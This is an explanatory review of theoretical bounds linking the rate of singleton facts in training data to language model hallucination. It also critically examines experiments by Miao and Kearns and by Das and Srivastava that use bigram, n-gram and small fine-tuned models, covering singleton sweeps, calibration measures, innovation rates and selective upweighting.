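# Experiments linking facts seen once in training to language model hallucination

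## What the theory predicts about facts seen once

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by fitting a probability distribution to a very large collection of text. Their writing is usually fluent but sometimes false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and requested an answer only if it had one. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

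Proposed explanations for hallucination include falsehoods in the training data, outdated data, and questions unlike anything in training. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech isolated a purely statistical cause that remains even when every training document is true and the world never changes. They proved that the rate of hallucination depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns published experiments on this theorem in 2025. Judging such experiments requires the theorem's exact statement, which uses terms that need to be defined first.

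### Singletons and the facts nobody has seen

An arbitrary fact doesn't follow from any rule, so somebody has to observe it. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and Vempala also use lunches, such as Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. The inequality 572 < 120523, by contrast, follows from a rule that a learner can pick up and apply correctly to new cases. The theorem gives no reason for a model to fail on facts of this kind.

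In a training corpus of ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday, three might give Ana's, two Ben's, and one each Carla's, Dev's, Elif's, Femi's and Greta's. The five facts that occur exactly once are called singleton facts, or "monofacts" in several papers. The singleton rate is their number divided by the number of training examples, here 5/10 or 50%. The theory does not use the share of distinct facts that are singletons, which here is 5/7 or 71%.

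The singleton rate matters because it estimates the missing mass, which nobody can count directly. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is not in the training data. If we remove one sentence from the corpus of ten, the other nine still contain its fact if the sentence is one of Ana's or Ben's, but not if it is one of the five singletons. If we do this for every sentence in turn, the removed fact is new five times out of ten, which is exactly the singleton rate. The rate therefore measures how often a new draw gives a fact that is missing from n − 1 examples, and one more example hardly changes that. A fact with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all facts. The expected singleton rate is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), and the two sums differ by at most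 1/n. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and it works for any distribution. Kalai and Vempala show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the singleton rate lies within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the missing mass, a bound that guarantees nothing for ten sentences but is good for a million.

The theory uses singleton facts to estimate how much lies outside the corpus, and the hallucinations that the theorem counts concern people who are not in it. The theory does not predict that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model can memorize Greta's birthday perfectly from its one sentence. The theorem sets a lower bound on the hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's freely generated statements that are false. This bound does not apply to prompted recall error, the share of direct questions about known facts that a model answers wrongly.

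Kalai and Vempala argue that even a corpus the size of the web contains facts that appear only once, because builders of training corpora work hard to remove duplicates and because minutes of public meetings and similar posts contain plenty of details nobody repeats. In data that follow a power law, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the sample grows.

### Calibration

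The theory also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to a model that generates statements. They group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if it gives each group the same total probability as the true source does.

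Calibration is a weak requirement. A model identical to the source meets it, and so does a model that spreads its output evenly over every possible statement, true or false. Miscalibration measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. The calculation groups statements to which the model gives equal probability, replaces each statement's true probability with its group's average, and takes the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the result and the model's distribution. Miscalibration ranges from 0, which is perfect calibration, to 1. Few statements in real data have exactly equal probabilities, so the definition for real data uses b bins, each holding a roughly equal share of the model's output.

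A model that only repeats sentences from the ten-sentence corpus never hallucinates, but it can be badly miscalibrated. If half of the source's probability belongs to birthdays outside the corpus, the model gives those statements a total probability of zero instead of one half, so its miscalibration is at least 0.5.

The definition applies to statements, however they are worded, rather than to single words. This is deliberate, because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish. However, statement-level miscalibration is infeasible to compute for a large model writing ordinary prose, where any fact can be phrased in countless ways. Kalai and Vempala remark that experiments may be easier in synthetic settings, where each fact has one fixed form.

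Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives a reason to expect a model to be calibrated. It minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually occurs, and a model with a simple calibration error could lower that penalty by rescaling its probabilities. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, provide some direct evidence. They show good calibration on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and clearly worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But picking among options A to D is very different from generating statements freely, so the plots are only suggestive.

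Kalai and Vempala prove that calibration forces a model to hallucinate. It would be more natural to state the theorem in terms of the training penalty, but they explain that a good training score does not force hallucination. Any hallucinating model can be changed so that 99% of its outputs are just the word "yay". The new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its penalty per document goes up by at most log 100, which is little for a long document.

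### The 2024 bound

With these definitions the main result, in its simplest form, reads:

> hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The symbols are as follows.

- The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model generates, with no prompt, is false.
- n is the number of training documents.
- m expresses how rare truth is among plausible statements: true ones number at most e^(−m) times the false ones. (The paper's own letter is s.)
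- δ is the chance that one allows for the inequality to fail. Setting δ = 0.01 gives a bound that holds with 99% probability, and smaller values of δ make both error terms larger.

The learning algorithm appears nowhere. The bound holds for transformers, for tables of word counts and for anything else that turns documents into a distribution over text. What it does need is a set of assumptions about the world:

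- The training documents are independent draws from one fixed source.
- Each document contains at most one fact of the kind in question.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, as the term with m requires.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and equally likely on average to come up. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity and regard it as the most important condition.

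The birthday corpus slightly violates regularity, which is the precise version of "arbitrary". Once Ana's birthday is in the data, her other 364 dates cannot be true, while any date remains possible for someone who isn't in the data. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for this by letting the likeliest unseen statement be up to r times as probable as the average unseen one, and it multiplies the term with m by r. If the source covers a thousand people, and none of the unseen ones is much more prominent than the rest, r is about 1.007, so the effect is negligible. Habits can make r enormous. This is appropriate, because if somebody eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and get unseen lunches right.

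Some of the other assumptions are plainly false of real text, which contains errors, duplicates and many facts per page. Kalai and Vempala treat most of these assumptions as conservative, because if a model must hallucinate even when trained on perfect data, messy data should hardly reduce hallucination. They make an exception for documents with several facts, which might make hallucination less likely and put the real minimum hallucination rate below the theoretical one.

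The proof starts with the share of the model's output that consists of unseen statements. Apart from miscalibration, this share must roughly equal the missing mass, because a calibrated model gives groups of statements the probability they have in the source. Averaging within groups can shift some probability from unseen statements to seen ones, but only a little, since there are so few seen ones. The proof then subtracts the unseen statements that happen to be true, which leaves the false ones. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so the true ones make up only a small share of its output. These two small losses produce the term with m, and the 1/δ in it comes from Markov's inequality, a crude way of turning an average into a guarantee. The square root comes from the last step, which replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate because only the singleton rate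 can be counted.

The probability 1 − δ in the guarantee is taken over a random choice of world as well as a random choice of training data. A program could beat the bound in one particular world if it contained the right birthdays, whether by luck or because its author typed them in, but no program can beat it in most of the worlds that fit the assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate, so no substantially higher floor can hold for every calibrated model. The algorithm memorizes the corpus. With probability equal to the singleton rate it picks an unseen statement at random, and otherwise it picks one it has seen. On the ten sentences, it would recite a known birthday half of the time and invent one the other half. Kalai and Vempala admit that it is useless as a language model, and real models can hallucinate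 far more often.

If the data mix several types of fact, the bound applies to each type with its own singleton rate and miscalibration, though with slightly larger error terms. In Kalai and Vempala's example, if half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that appears only once in the data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. By contrast, few references to books and articles should be singletons, because authors, journals and indexes repeat them. The theorem therefore does not account for invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity.

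### Prompts and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem does not account for users asking a model questions, which is how people mostly use language models, or for the model declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues added both in the 2025 preprint. The journal version, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with the same bound.

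In this setting prompts arrive from a fixed distribution. Each has one correct answer, which nature picks uniformly at random and independently of the other prompts, and each has a fixed probability that the source answers it instead of giving "I don't know". An abstention counts as valid. A prompt is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the N training examples with a real answer, and the singleton rate is again the number of singletons divided by N. Then with at least 99% probability:

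> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

A birthday question has at least 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The calibration gap, which the paper writes as δ (not the failure probability above), replaces miscalibration, and keeping it small is a much weaker requirement. It is defined using the responses to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by that smallest number of wrong answers. The gap is the difference between the total probability of those responses under the model and under the source. One can estimate it by drawing samples from each and counting how many exceed the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap equals the slope of the training penalty when one scales those probabilities up or down together. A model that can make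 this adjustment and is at a minimum of the penalty therefore has a gap of zero. But a gap of zero at one threshold proves little about a model, because uniform guessing also achieves it and common measures of calibration error cover all thresholds.

The proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a response as valid if its probability exceeds the threshold, and tests it on an even mix of true responses and random wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate as a generator is at least about twice its error rate on this test. Training cannot depend on answers the data do not contain, so those answers can be treated as if they were chosen after training finished. No classifier can therefore do better than chance on people absent from the training data. Half of the missing mass is misclassified, so the generator's error rate is at least about equal to the missing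 mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The theory also gives a matching upper limit, since an efficient algorithm can keep its error rate below the singleton rate, to within 13/√N. The algorithm memorizes the answers it has seen. On an unseen prompt, it abstains exactly as often as the source would and otherwise guesses. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), its calibration gap is zero at every threshold, not just at the one in the theorem. This also shows why including "I don't know" in the training data does not eliminate hallucination. A calibrated model reproduces the source's rate of abstention, which does not depend on which birthdays the model lacks. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its calibration gap would equal the share of prompts that the source answers.

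The best-known illustration is again about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the two percentages measure different things. By the paper's definition, the first is a share of training examples, such as 200 people with one mention each among 1,000 sentences that state a birthday. The second is a share of answers, weighted by how often each prompt comes up, and in the ideal case the wrong answers are all about people outside the data. The *Nature* article compares this with country capitals. Nearly all of them appear many times, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem is also consistent with frequent errors.

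None of these papers tests the relation. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* article reports experiments, but only on how answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and compared grading rules that do and do not tell the model how much an abstention is worth. They did not count facts in those models' training data. The article's Methods section refers readers to Miao and Kearns for the singleton relation and describes their work as largely confirming the relation.

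### What an experiment could find

Hallucination should rise with the singleton rate when miscalibration stays the same. Strictly, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate, which rises by ten percentage points when the singleton rate rises by ten. A model far above the bound, for instance because it stores facts badly, could keep the same hallucination rate while the bound rose. A measured slope near one is therefore evidence that models stay close to the bound and rise with it, which the theorem does not guarantee.

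More miscalibration permits less hallucination but does not guarantee it. In the ten-sentence example, the singleton rate and missing mass are both 50%. If we ignore the error terms, a model that moves 20 percentage points of its output from invented birthdays to memorized ones has a miscalibration of 0.2 and hallucinates about 30% of the time, which is the new lower bound. A model that moves 20 points the other way has the same miscalibration but hallucinates about 70% of the time. So an experimenter who wants fewer falsehoods has to miscalibrate the model towards overconfidence in what the training data contain.

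Finally, no model that meets the assumptions should fall below the floor, except in the small fraction of cases that δ allows for. This is the prediction an experiment could refute outright, by repeatedly finding that a model's hallucination rate plus its miscalibration is less than the singleton rate by more than the error terms. The experimenter would need to know the true probability of every statement to compute miscalibration, and would need to tell true statements from false ones without dispute. Neither is realistic outside a world that the experimenter has built.

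## Varying the share of singleton facts in small models

An experimenter who writes the list of true statements and decides how common each one is meets both requirements from the start. Miao and Kearns (2025), of the University of Pennsylvania, did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* with film facts and invented biographies, and trained language models on samples from each. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a heavily revised version on 19 February 2026. In half of the experiments, they trained the models in the ordinary way and varied only the data. In the other half, they also disturbed the models' calibration by repeating some of the training examples.

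Miao and Kearns tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They used the theorem as a guide to what to vary and did not test its inequality directly. They had tried treating the inequality as an equation and estimating its coefficients, but the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they looked for the direction of the effect instead.

### How repetition sets the singleton rate

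Choosing the singletons by hand would break the theorem's assumption that training examples are independent draws from one source, and without that assumption the singleton rate no longer estimates the missing mass. Miao and Kearns therefore controlled the source and left the singletons to chance:

1. They started from a list of true facts.
2. For each fact they drew a repetition count at random and put that many copies into a pool. The pool serves as the true distribution, so a fact with fifty copies is fifty times as probable as a fact with one.
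3. They drew the training examples from the pool, putting each one back before the next draw.

The counts came from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Before rounding, the chance that a count exceeds x is x^(−γ), where γ is the shape parameter. When γ is 4, one fact in 10,000 has a count above 10. When γ is 1, one in ten has a count above 10, and one in a thousand has a count above 1,000. A few very large counts then make up much of the pool, so many draws repeat the same facts and fewer facts appear exactly once. With a high γ the counts are nearly equal, and if the list is also long compared with the sample, most draws produce a fact that is never drawn again. In the 2025 version, the singleton rate fell from about 80% to about zero as γ went from 4 to 1, most steeply below 2.

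Miao and Kearns also tried Gaussian and Poisson counts, which bunch around their average. The Gaussian counts only gave singleton rates between about 70% and 90%, however much they changed the settings, and the Poisson counts were no better. These rates are close to what we would expect if all the facts on the list were equally common, which is about e^(−n/N) for N facts and a sample of n draws. With 50,000 facts and 10,000 draws this is 82%, whether the pool holds two copies of each fact or two hundred, because only the proportions matter. In the Gaussian runs the standard deviation was always half the mean, so raising the mean multiplied all the counts and left their proportions nearly unchanged. Poisson counts become more even, relative to their mean, as the mean grows. Shortening the list would lower the rate even with equal counts, to 37% with 10,000 facts or about 14% with 5,000. The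 Pareto distribution covers the whole range with one parameter, and it resembles the power laws that linguists find in natural text.

The paper describes the singleton rate it plots as the fraction of facts seen exactly once, which could mean a fraction of the distinct facts or of the training examples. The theorem requires the fraction of training examples. The two fractions are equal at 0% and 100% but differ in between (for the ten birthday sentences, 71% of distinct facts but 50% of training examples), so the choice would change the shape of a curve but not its endpoints.

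### Film facts in a bigram model

For the first test, Miao and Kearns took film facts from the non-commercial dataset of IMDb, an online film database. Each fact is a row of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 rows drawn from this data, had it generate 10,000 rows, and counted a generated row as a hallucination if it was not on the list of true rows. Each training document held one fact in a fixed form, matching the theorem's assumptions.

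The model was a bigram model, which chooses each item by looking only at the item before it. Training consists of counting. The model records how often each item starts a row and how often each item follows each other item, and it turns these counts into probabilities. The probability of a whole row is then

> g(row) = g(t₁) · g(t₂ | t₁) · g(t₃ | t₂) · g(t₄ | t₃) · g(t₅ | t₄) · g(t₆ | t₅)

where t₁ to t₆ are the six items. Such a model costs almost nothing to train, so Miao and Kearns could produce thousands of them, and anybody can work out exactly what one will do.

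It fabricates by joining the first half of one true row to the second half of another. Suppose that the training data consist of these two rows:

- Sigourney Weaver, Michael Biehn, *Aliens*, James Cameron, action, 1986
- Leonardo DiCaprio, Kate Winslet, *Titanic*, James Cameron, romance, 1997

The model starts with Weaver or DiCaprio, with equal probability, and follows that row as far as James Cameron, because each earlier item has only one possible successor. After Cameron, the counts contain one "action" and one "romance", and the model keeps no record of the film it has just named. It therefore switches rows half of the time, which makes half of its output false. For example, it may describe *Titanic* as an action film from 1986.

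Uneven repetition changes this. With nine copies of the *Titanic* row and one of the *Aliens* row, the model usually starts in the *Titanic* row and stays there. It switches rows with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, so only 18% of its output is false. Miao and Kearns explain their results the same way, saying that when some facts are much more common than others, the common facts' word pairs dominate the counts and the model memorizes those transitions.

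The model can also make errors because it uses a single table of counts for all positions in the row. For example, if Clint Eastwood appears in the data as both an actor and a director, the model may follow his name with a genre where a co-star belongs. Such a row is not on the list of true rows, so it also counts as a hallucination.

In the published results, the hallucination rate rises roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate goes from 0% to 100%. The 2025 version reported a rise from about 0% to 45% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 80%, and a similar pattern when the counts followed Zipf's law, the power law that describes word frequencies. Trigram models showed qualitatively the same pattern. Models that use longer contexts memorize better and hallucinate less.

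Miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate in these runs, so a slope of only about one half does not contradict the lower bound. For the same reason, the sweep does not isolate the effect of the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns sorted the generated statements into bins by the model's confidence to see where the miscalibration lay. As singleton rates and hallucination fell, miscalibration in the lowest-confidence bin shrank towards zero. They conclude that both the overall size of the miscalibration and its direction in each bin matter for hallucination.

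### A stand-in for miscalibration

For data whose true distribution is unknown, Miao and Kearns propose a substitute for miscalibration that uses the training sample instead. They sort statements into bins by the probability the model gives them, with the lower edge of each bin at 90% of its upper edge. For each bin B they compare p̂(B), the share of the training sample that falls into it, with g(B), the model's total probability for it. The comparison is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

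> D = Σ p̂(B) · log( p̂(B) / g(B) ), summed over all bins

Miao and Kearns's version of the lower bound replaces miscalibration with √(D/2) and adds an error term for the difference between the sample and the source. They put this term at about 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, for 200 bins, 100,000 training examples and 99% confidence. The same formula gives about 8.5 points for 10,000 examples, the number in the film experiment. In the bigram runs, D rose and fell with the true miscalibration, which they could compute because they had built the source. Their reported miscalibration values use the exact definition.

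However, the new inequality, as stated in the paper's main text, cannot hold for every model. A model that reproduces its training examples in exactly the proportions of the sample agrees with the sample in every bin, so D is zero. The inequality then implies that this model hallucinates at nearly the singleton rate, but it never hallucinates. The mistake seems to come from a step in the proof sketch that bounds the sampling error as if the bins were fixed in advance, when they depend on a model fitted to the same sample. A low D is therefore no evidence of calibration in a model that can memorize, though D may still be a useful indicator for bigram models, which constantly recombine their training text.

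### From a long prompt to fine-tuned models

Miao and Kearns also wanted to test a neural language model, because a table of counts is very different from ChatGPT. In the 2025 version, they used Gemini, Google's family of models, without training it. They put more than 1,000 statements into a single prompt and relied on in-context learning, the ability of large models to pick up a pattern from the text in their prompt.

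The statements came from a synthetic collection of one million, all following one template. In each, a person with an invented name met somebody whose name was a random string of letters, on a day identified by a random ten-digit number. They whispered in an invented language about a secret message from a cave in an invented city, and the message was a random string encoding 16 bytes. Over 100 rounds at each setting, Gemini's hallucination rate rose as the singleton rate went from 10% to 90%. With Gaussian counts, which again covered only singleton rates from 70% to 90%, Miao and Kearns found no relation between the two rates.

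This experiment was a weak test of a theorem about training, since a prompt does not change the model's weights. There are 2^128 possible 16-byte strings, so guessing a true statement that was missing from the prompt was practically impossible. In practice, the experiment measured how often Gemini copied a line instead of composing a new one, and it is unclear what calibration would mean in that case. In the published version, experiments that fine-tune smaller models replace this one.

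For the fine-tuning, Miao and Kearns made 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with seven attributes: name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They are written in ordinary prose, unlike the film rows. The people are invented, so the models' earlier training data cannot have included facts about them. The repetition counts again came from Pareto distributions, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The four models were T5-small and T5-large from Google and GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large from OpenAI.

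Miao and Kearns measured the hallucination rate by letting the fine-tuned model write biographies without a prompt and checking them against the list of true ones. They measured prompted recall error by giving the model the beginning of a statement about a known person and checking how it filled in the rest.

Hallucination was consistently lower at lower singleton rates, as in the bigram test. Lower singleton rates also shortened the learning plateaus, the stretches of training when a model's recall of new facts hardly improves. As training went on, prompted recall error gradually fell, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

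This difference is probably the most interesting result of the ordinary training runs, because it fits the theory's distinction between facts a model has seen and facts it has not. More training should help a model complete statements about people in its data, but it can't teach the model about anyone else. The difference could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a generated biography is false if any of its attributes is wrong. A model that gets each of six attributes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, produces a fully correct biography only 53% of the time (0.9^6). It would get only 10% of single blanks wrong, but nearly half of its biographies would be false, even if all of them were about people in the training data.

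T5 and GPT-2 date from 2019, and the largest of the four models tested has about 770 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the largest models in use today. The lower bound applies to models of any size, but how far a model's hallucination rate exceeds it depends on how well the model stores facts. Small models store facts badly, so a curve measured on GPT-2 medium may mostly reflect errors that a larger model would not make.

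### What else changes with the singleton rate

Comparing a training set with many singletons to one with few is harder than it looks, because at a fixed sample size the singleton rate is tied to the number of distinct facts. Each singleton uses up one example. Every other fact in the sample uses at least two. For a sample of 10,000 examples, this gives the following limits:

| Singleton rate | Distinct facts in the sample | Average exposures per fact |
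|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,001 to 5,500 | 1.8 to 10 |
| 50% | 5,001 to 7,500 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| 90% | 9,001 to 9,500 | 1.05 to 1.1 |

The ranges for 10% and 90% do not overlap. However, a model trained at the high end has to learn far more facts and sees each one far fewer times. Either difference could raise the hallucination rate independently of the missing mass, because a model with limited capacity confuses facts when it has to store too many, and almost any learner does worse on something it has seen once than on something it has seen ten times. The theorem is about facts missing from the training data, so it does not address these failures to store facts that are present.

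The two film rows show that the explanations can differ widely. If the training data contain each row twice instead of once, the singleton rate drops from 100% to 0%. The bigram model's probabilities stay the same because doubling every count cancels out, and half of its output is still false. If the two rows are the only true ones, there is also no missing mass, because the training data contain every true row. By contrast, the nine-to-one mixture reduced fabrication because its counts were uneven. A bigram model's output depends on which rows share an item and how uneven the counts are. The Pareto parameter directly changes this unevenness, and the singleton rate changes with it.

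Miao and Kearns's own Gaussian runs suggest the same thing. On the Pareto line, raising the share of singletons from 70% to 90% should add about ten percentage points of hallucination. With Gaussian counts, the relation over this range was much weaker for the bigram models and absent for Gemini. The range is narrow and noise may have hidden an effect, but the result is what one would expect if hallucination depended mainly on how uneven the counts were. Miao and Kearns attribute the result to Gaussian counts making the transitions between words too even.

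An experimenter could separate some of these factors by changing the singleton rate while keeping the number of distinct facts and the average exposure fixed. Suppose 10,000 examples cover 5,200 distinct facts. If 1,000 of the facts are singletons and the other 4,200 share the remaining 9,000 examples, the singleton rate is 10%. If 5,000 are singletons and the other 200 share the remaining 5,000 examples, it is 50%, although the counts are also much more uneven. A Pareto sweep changes all of these at once. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) later set singleton rates directly in larger models and report that the diversity of the training set does not explain their effect, but they counted correct discoveries rather than falsehoods. They also write that Miao and Kearns showed that novelty in the training set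 drives hallucination as the theorem predicts, but the sweeps establish only that the two rise together, not that novelty is the cause.

Miao and Kearns recommend heavy-tailed sampling to reduce hallucination because it produces fewer rare facts. For a fixed number of training examples, however, it also produces fewer distinct facts overall, so some of the improvement comes from teaching the model less. A set of 10,000 examples covers at most 5,500 people at a 10% singleton rate and at least 9,001 at a 90% rate.

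### Reviewers and replications

The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. These match Adam Kalai and Santosh S. Vempala, the theorem's two authors, and the earlier 2025 version thanks Kalai for helpful discussions. They are as well placed as anyone to check that an experiment measures what the theorem describes, but they may be less likely to object that the result might have nothing to do with the theorem, so replication by others would be more valuable than usual.

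No outside group appears to have repeated either singleton sweep. The closest work is an appendix to a theoretical paper from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They sampled a training corpus with replacement from Miao and Kearns's public dataset of 10,000 biographies, this time formatted as bare rows of seven items, and trained n-gram models of orders 2 (the bigram model) to 5 on it. A model of order n predicts each item from the n − 1 items before it. They varied the model's order, not the singleton rate, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the rising line.

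Das and Srivastava counted how many generated rows were absent from the training corpus and how many were absent from the full dataset, which makes them false. The two counts were equal, so every new row was false. They say one might have expected this, given how little structure the data have. It may even be unavoidable. An n-gram model built from plain counts can only produce items it has read. If no two people share a name, it can never name a person missing from its corpus, so it cannot give that person's birthday correctly. All its false rows then mix up people in the corpus, whereas in the theorem's ideal case the falsehoods are about people outside it. The n-gram experiments therefore produce hallucinations by the theorem's definition, but through a different mechanism from the one that makes the theorem interesting.

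Das and Srivastava also found that models of order 4 and 5 rarely produced a new row, so the hallucination rate of these models must have been close to zero whatever the singleton rate. This is compatible with the theorem, because a model that only repeats its training data is badly miscalibrated whenever much of the source is missing from that data. But Miao and Kearns write that the quantitative relation between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination stays the same across the n-gram orders they tried. If that is true of a plot of hallucination against the singleton rate, it can only hold for orders low enough that the model still combines parts of different rows, and the line from 0% to 50% describes the bigram model.

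### Counting what is absent from the training data

The appendix supports a broader idea about what makes hallucination unavoidable. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that does not appear in the training data. Unlike miscalibration, this rate is easy to measure for anyone who has the model and its training data, because they can generate statements and check whether the data contains them without knowing which are true.

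If everything in the training data is true, as the theorem assumes, then a false statement must be a new one. The hallucination rate can therefore never exceed the innovation rate. The other direction takes a little more work. Let K be the largest number of true statements that the world can contain, and let |U| be the number of possible statements outside the training data. The regularity assumption gives every unseen statement the same probability q of being true. The expected number of true statements among the unseen ones is q|U|, and this cannot be more than K, so q is at most K/|U|. On average, then, at most a share K/|U| of the model's new output is true. Markov's inequality turns the average into a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

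> hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

In a world of 1,000 people with one birthday each, K is 1,000 and there are about 364,000 unseen statements. With δ = 0.05 the factor is about 0.945. If half of a model's statements about birthdays are new, at least 47% of all its statements are false, with 95% confidence. (Das and Srivastava show that allowing for the slight irregularity of birthdays only costs a constant factor.)

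This formula does not include calibration. Kalai and Vempala had shown that calibrated models must hallucinate, which left open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava answer that it could, but only by never saying anything new. In their scheme, calibration and missing mass force a model to innovate, and innovation almost certainly leads to hallucination.

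A second guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − K/|U| (about 99.7% in the birthday world), is that the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. This bound is nearly certain to hold but very low, about a thousandth of the innovation rate with 1,000 birthdays. If a model spreads its new output thinly over many statements, the few true ones receive very little of it. If it concentrates on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false because the model has no way of picking a true one.

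The same factor, K + 1, appears when Das and Srivastava relate innovation to the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala have a version of their bound that does not assume unseen statements are equally probable on average. Its error term grows with the size of the corpus, and in the birthday world the bound becomes useless after about 363 training examples, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's replacement does not depend on corpus size in this way, so it rules out that possibility in principle. But it divides the missing mass by K + 1, so it gives little information about actual hallucination rates.

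#### The review experiment

In the biography data, no unseen row is more believable than another, so regularity roughly holds and the match between innovation and hallucination is expected. Das and Srivastava then tested ordinary text, where regularity fails. They took a public collection of about 3,000 customer reviews, removed punctuation and capitals, and kept the reviews of at most 20 words, which left 2,350 unique reviews with a vocabulary of 3,722 words. They trained n-gram models of orders 2 to 7 on these reviews, generated new texts from each model, and counted a text as a hallucination if a judge did not accept it as a review.

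Das and Srivastava labelled about 900 generated texts by whether each could be a review, leaving out duplicates and texts copied from the training data. Four large language models also judged the texts. They were each asked whether a given text was a review and had to answer 1 or 0.

For every judge, the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate across the six orders. Das and Srivastava also tried a looser measure that counts a text as new only if its meaning differs enough from every training review. They compared meanings using a small model that turns sentences into vectors, and required a cosine similarity below 0.95 to every review. This measure also closely tracked the judges' scores. It could help with very large corpora, where looking up exact matches is impractical, and it avoids counting a trivial rewording as an innovation.

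The experiment breaks the regularity assumption, because a sensible new sentence about bad service is much more likely to pass as a review than words in random order. A model that has learned some English can tell the two apart, so its new output could have been mostly acceptable, with a hallucination rate far below the innovation rate. Das and Srivastava did not find this gap, and they take this as a sign that the relation is robust when the assumptions fail.

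Some of the agreement between the two rates is guaranteed. If a copied review counts as valid, the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate. A model of order 7 mostly copies, so both of its rates must be low whatever the judges decide. Low-order models are more informative because much of their output is new. The judges rejected most of that new output, but bigram text is notoriously incoherent, and a judge asked whether something is a review is checking whether it makes sense. A fluent review that praises a dish the restaurant has never served would pass. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relation holds for modern large language models, whose new sentences nearly always make sense and are often true.

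The experiment is also relevant to the singleton rate, although Das and Srivastava did not design it to study that. All 2,350 training reviews are unique, so the singleton rate was 100% for all six orders. The hallucination rate still varied widely with the order, because the higher orders reproduced more training text and fabricated less.

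## Repeating some training examples to make a model overconfident

In the other half of their experiments, Miao and Kearns kept the data fixed and altered the model's calibration, which they had left uncontrolled while varying the data in the singleton sweeps. They argue that the singleton rate is hard to control directly because the data largely determine it, whereas a developer can always change how strongly a model learns its training examples. Their method, selective upweighting, repeats a chosen part of the training examples to make the model overconfident about them. It doesn't require knowing the true distribution, so in principle anyone who trains a model could use it.

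### Adding counts to a bigram model

In the film data, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 rows from the pool of film facts and count starts and transitions, which gives an ordinary bigram model.
2. Choose k of the 5,000 rows.
3. For each chosen row, add one to the count of its first item as a start, and one to the count of each of its five transitions.
4. Divide by the new totals so that the probabilities again sum to one, generate 5,000 rows, and check them against the list of true ones.

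Miao and Kearns raised k from 0 to 5,000 in steps of 312 and did this for several values of the Pareto parameter. Miscalibration jumped as soon as they upweighted the first 312 rows, about 6% of the data, and stayed high as k grew. Hallucination fell, in some cases by half, and it fell most when the singleton rate was high. As k approached 5,000, both returned to their starting values. This return is pure arithmetic, since doubling every count cancels out. (The published description of the method has hallucination rising at first, which contradicts the results. It is probably a slip for miscalibration, since the 2025 version predicts a rise in miscalibration at that point.)

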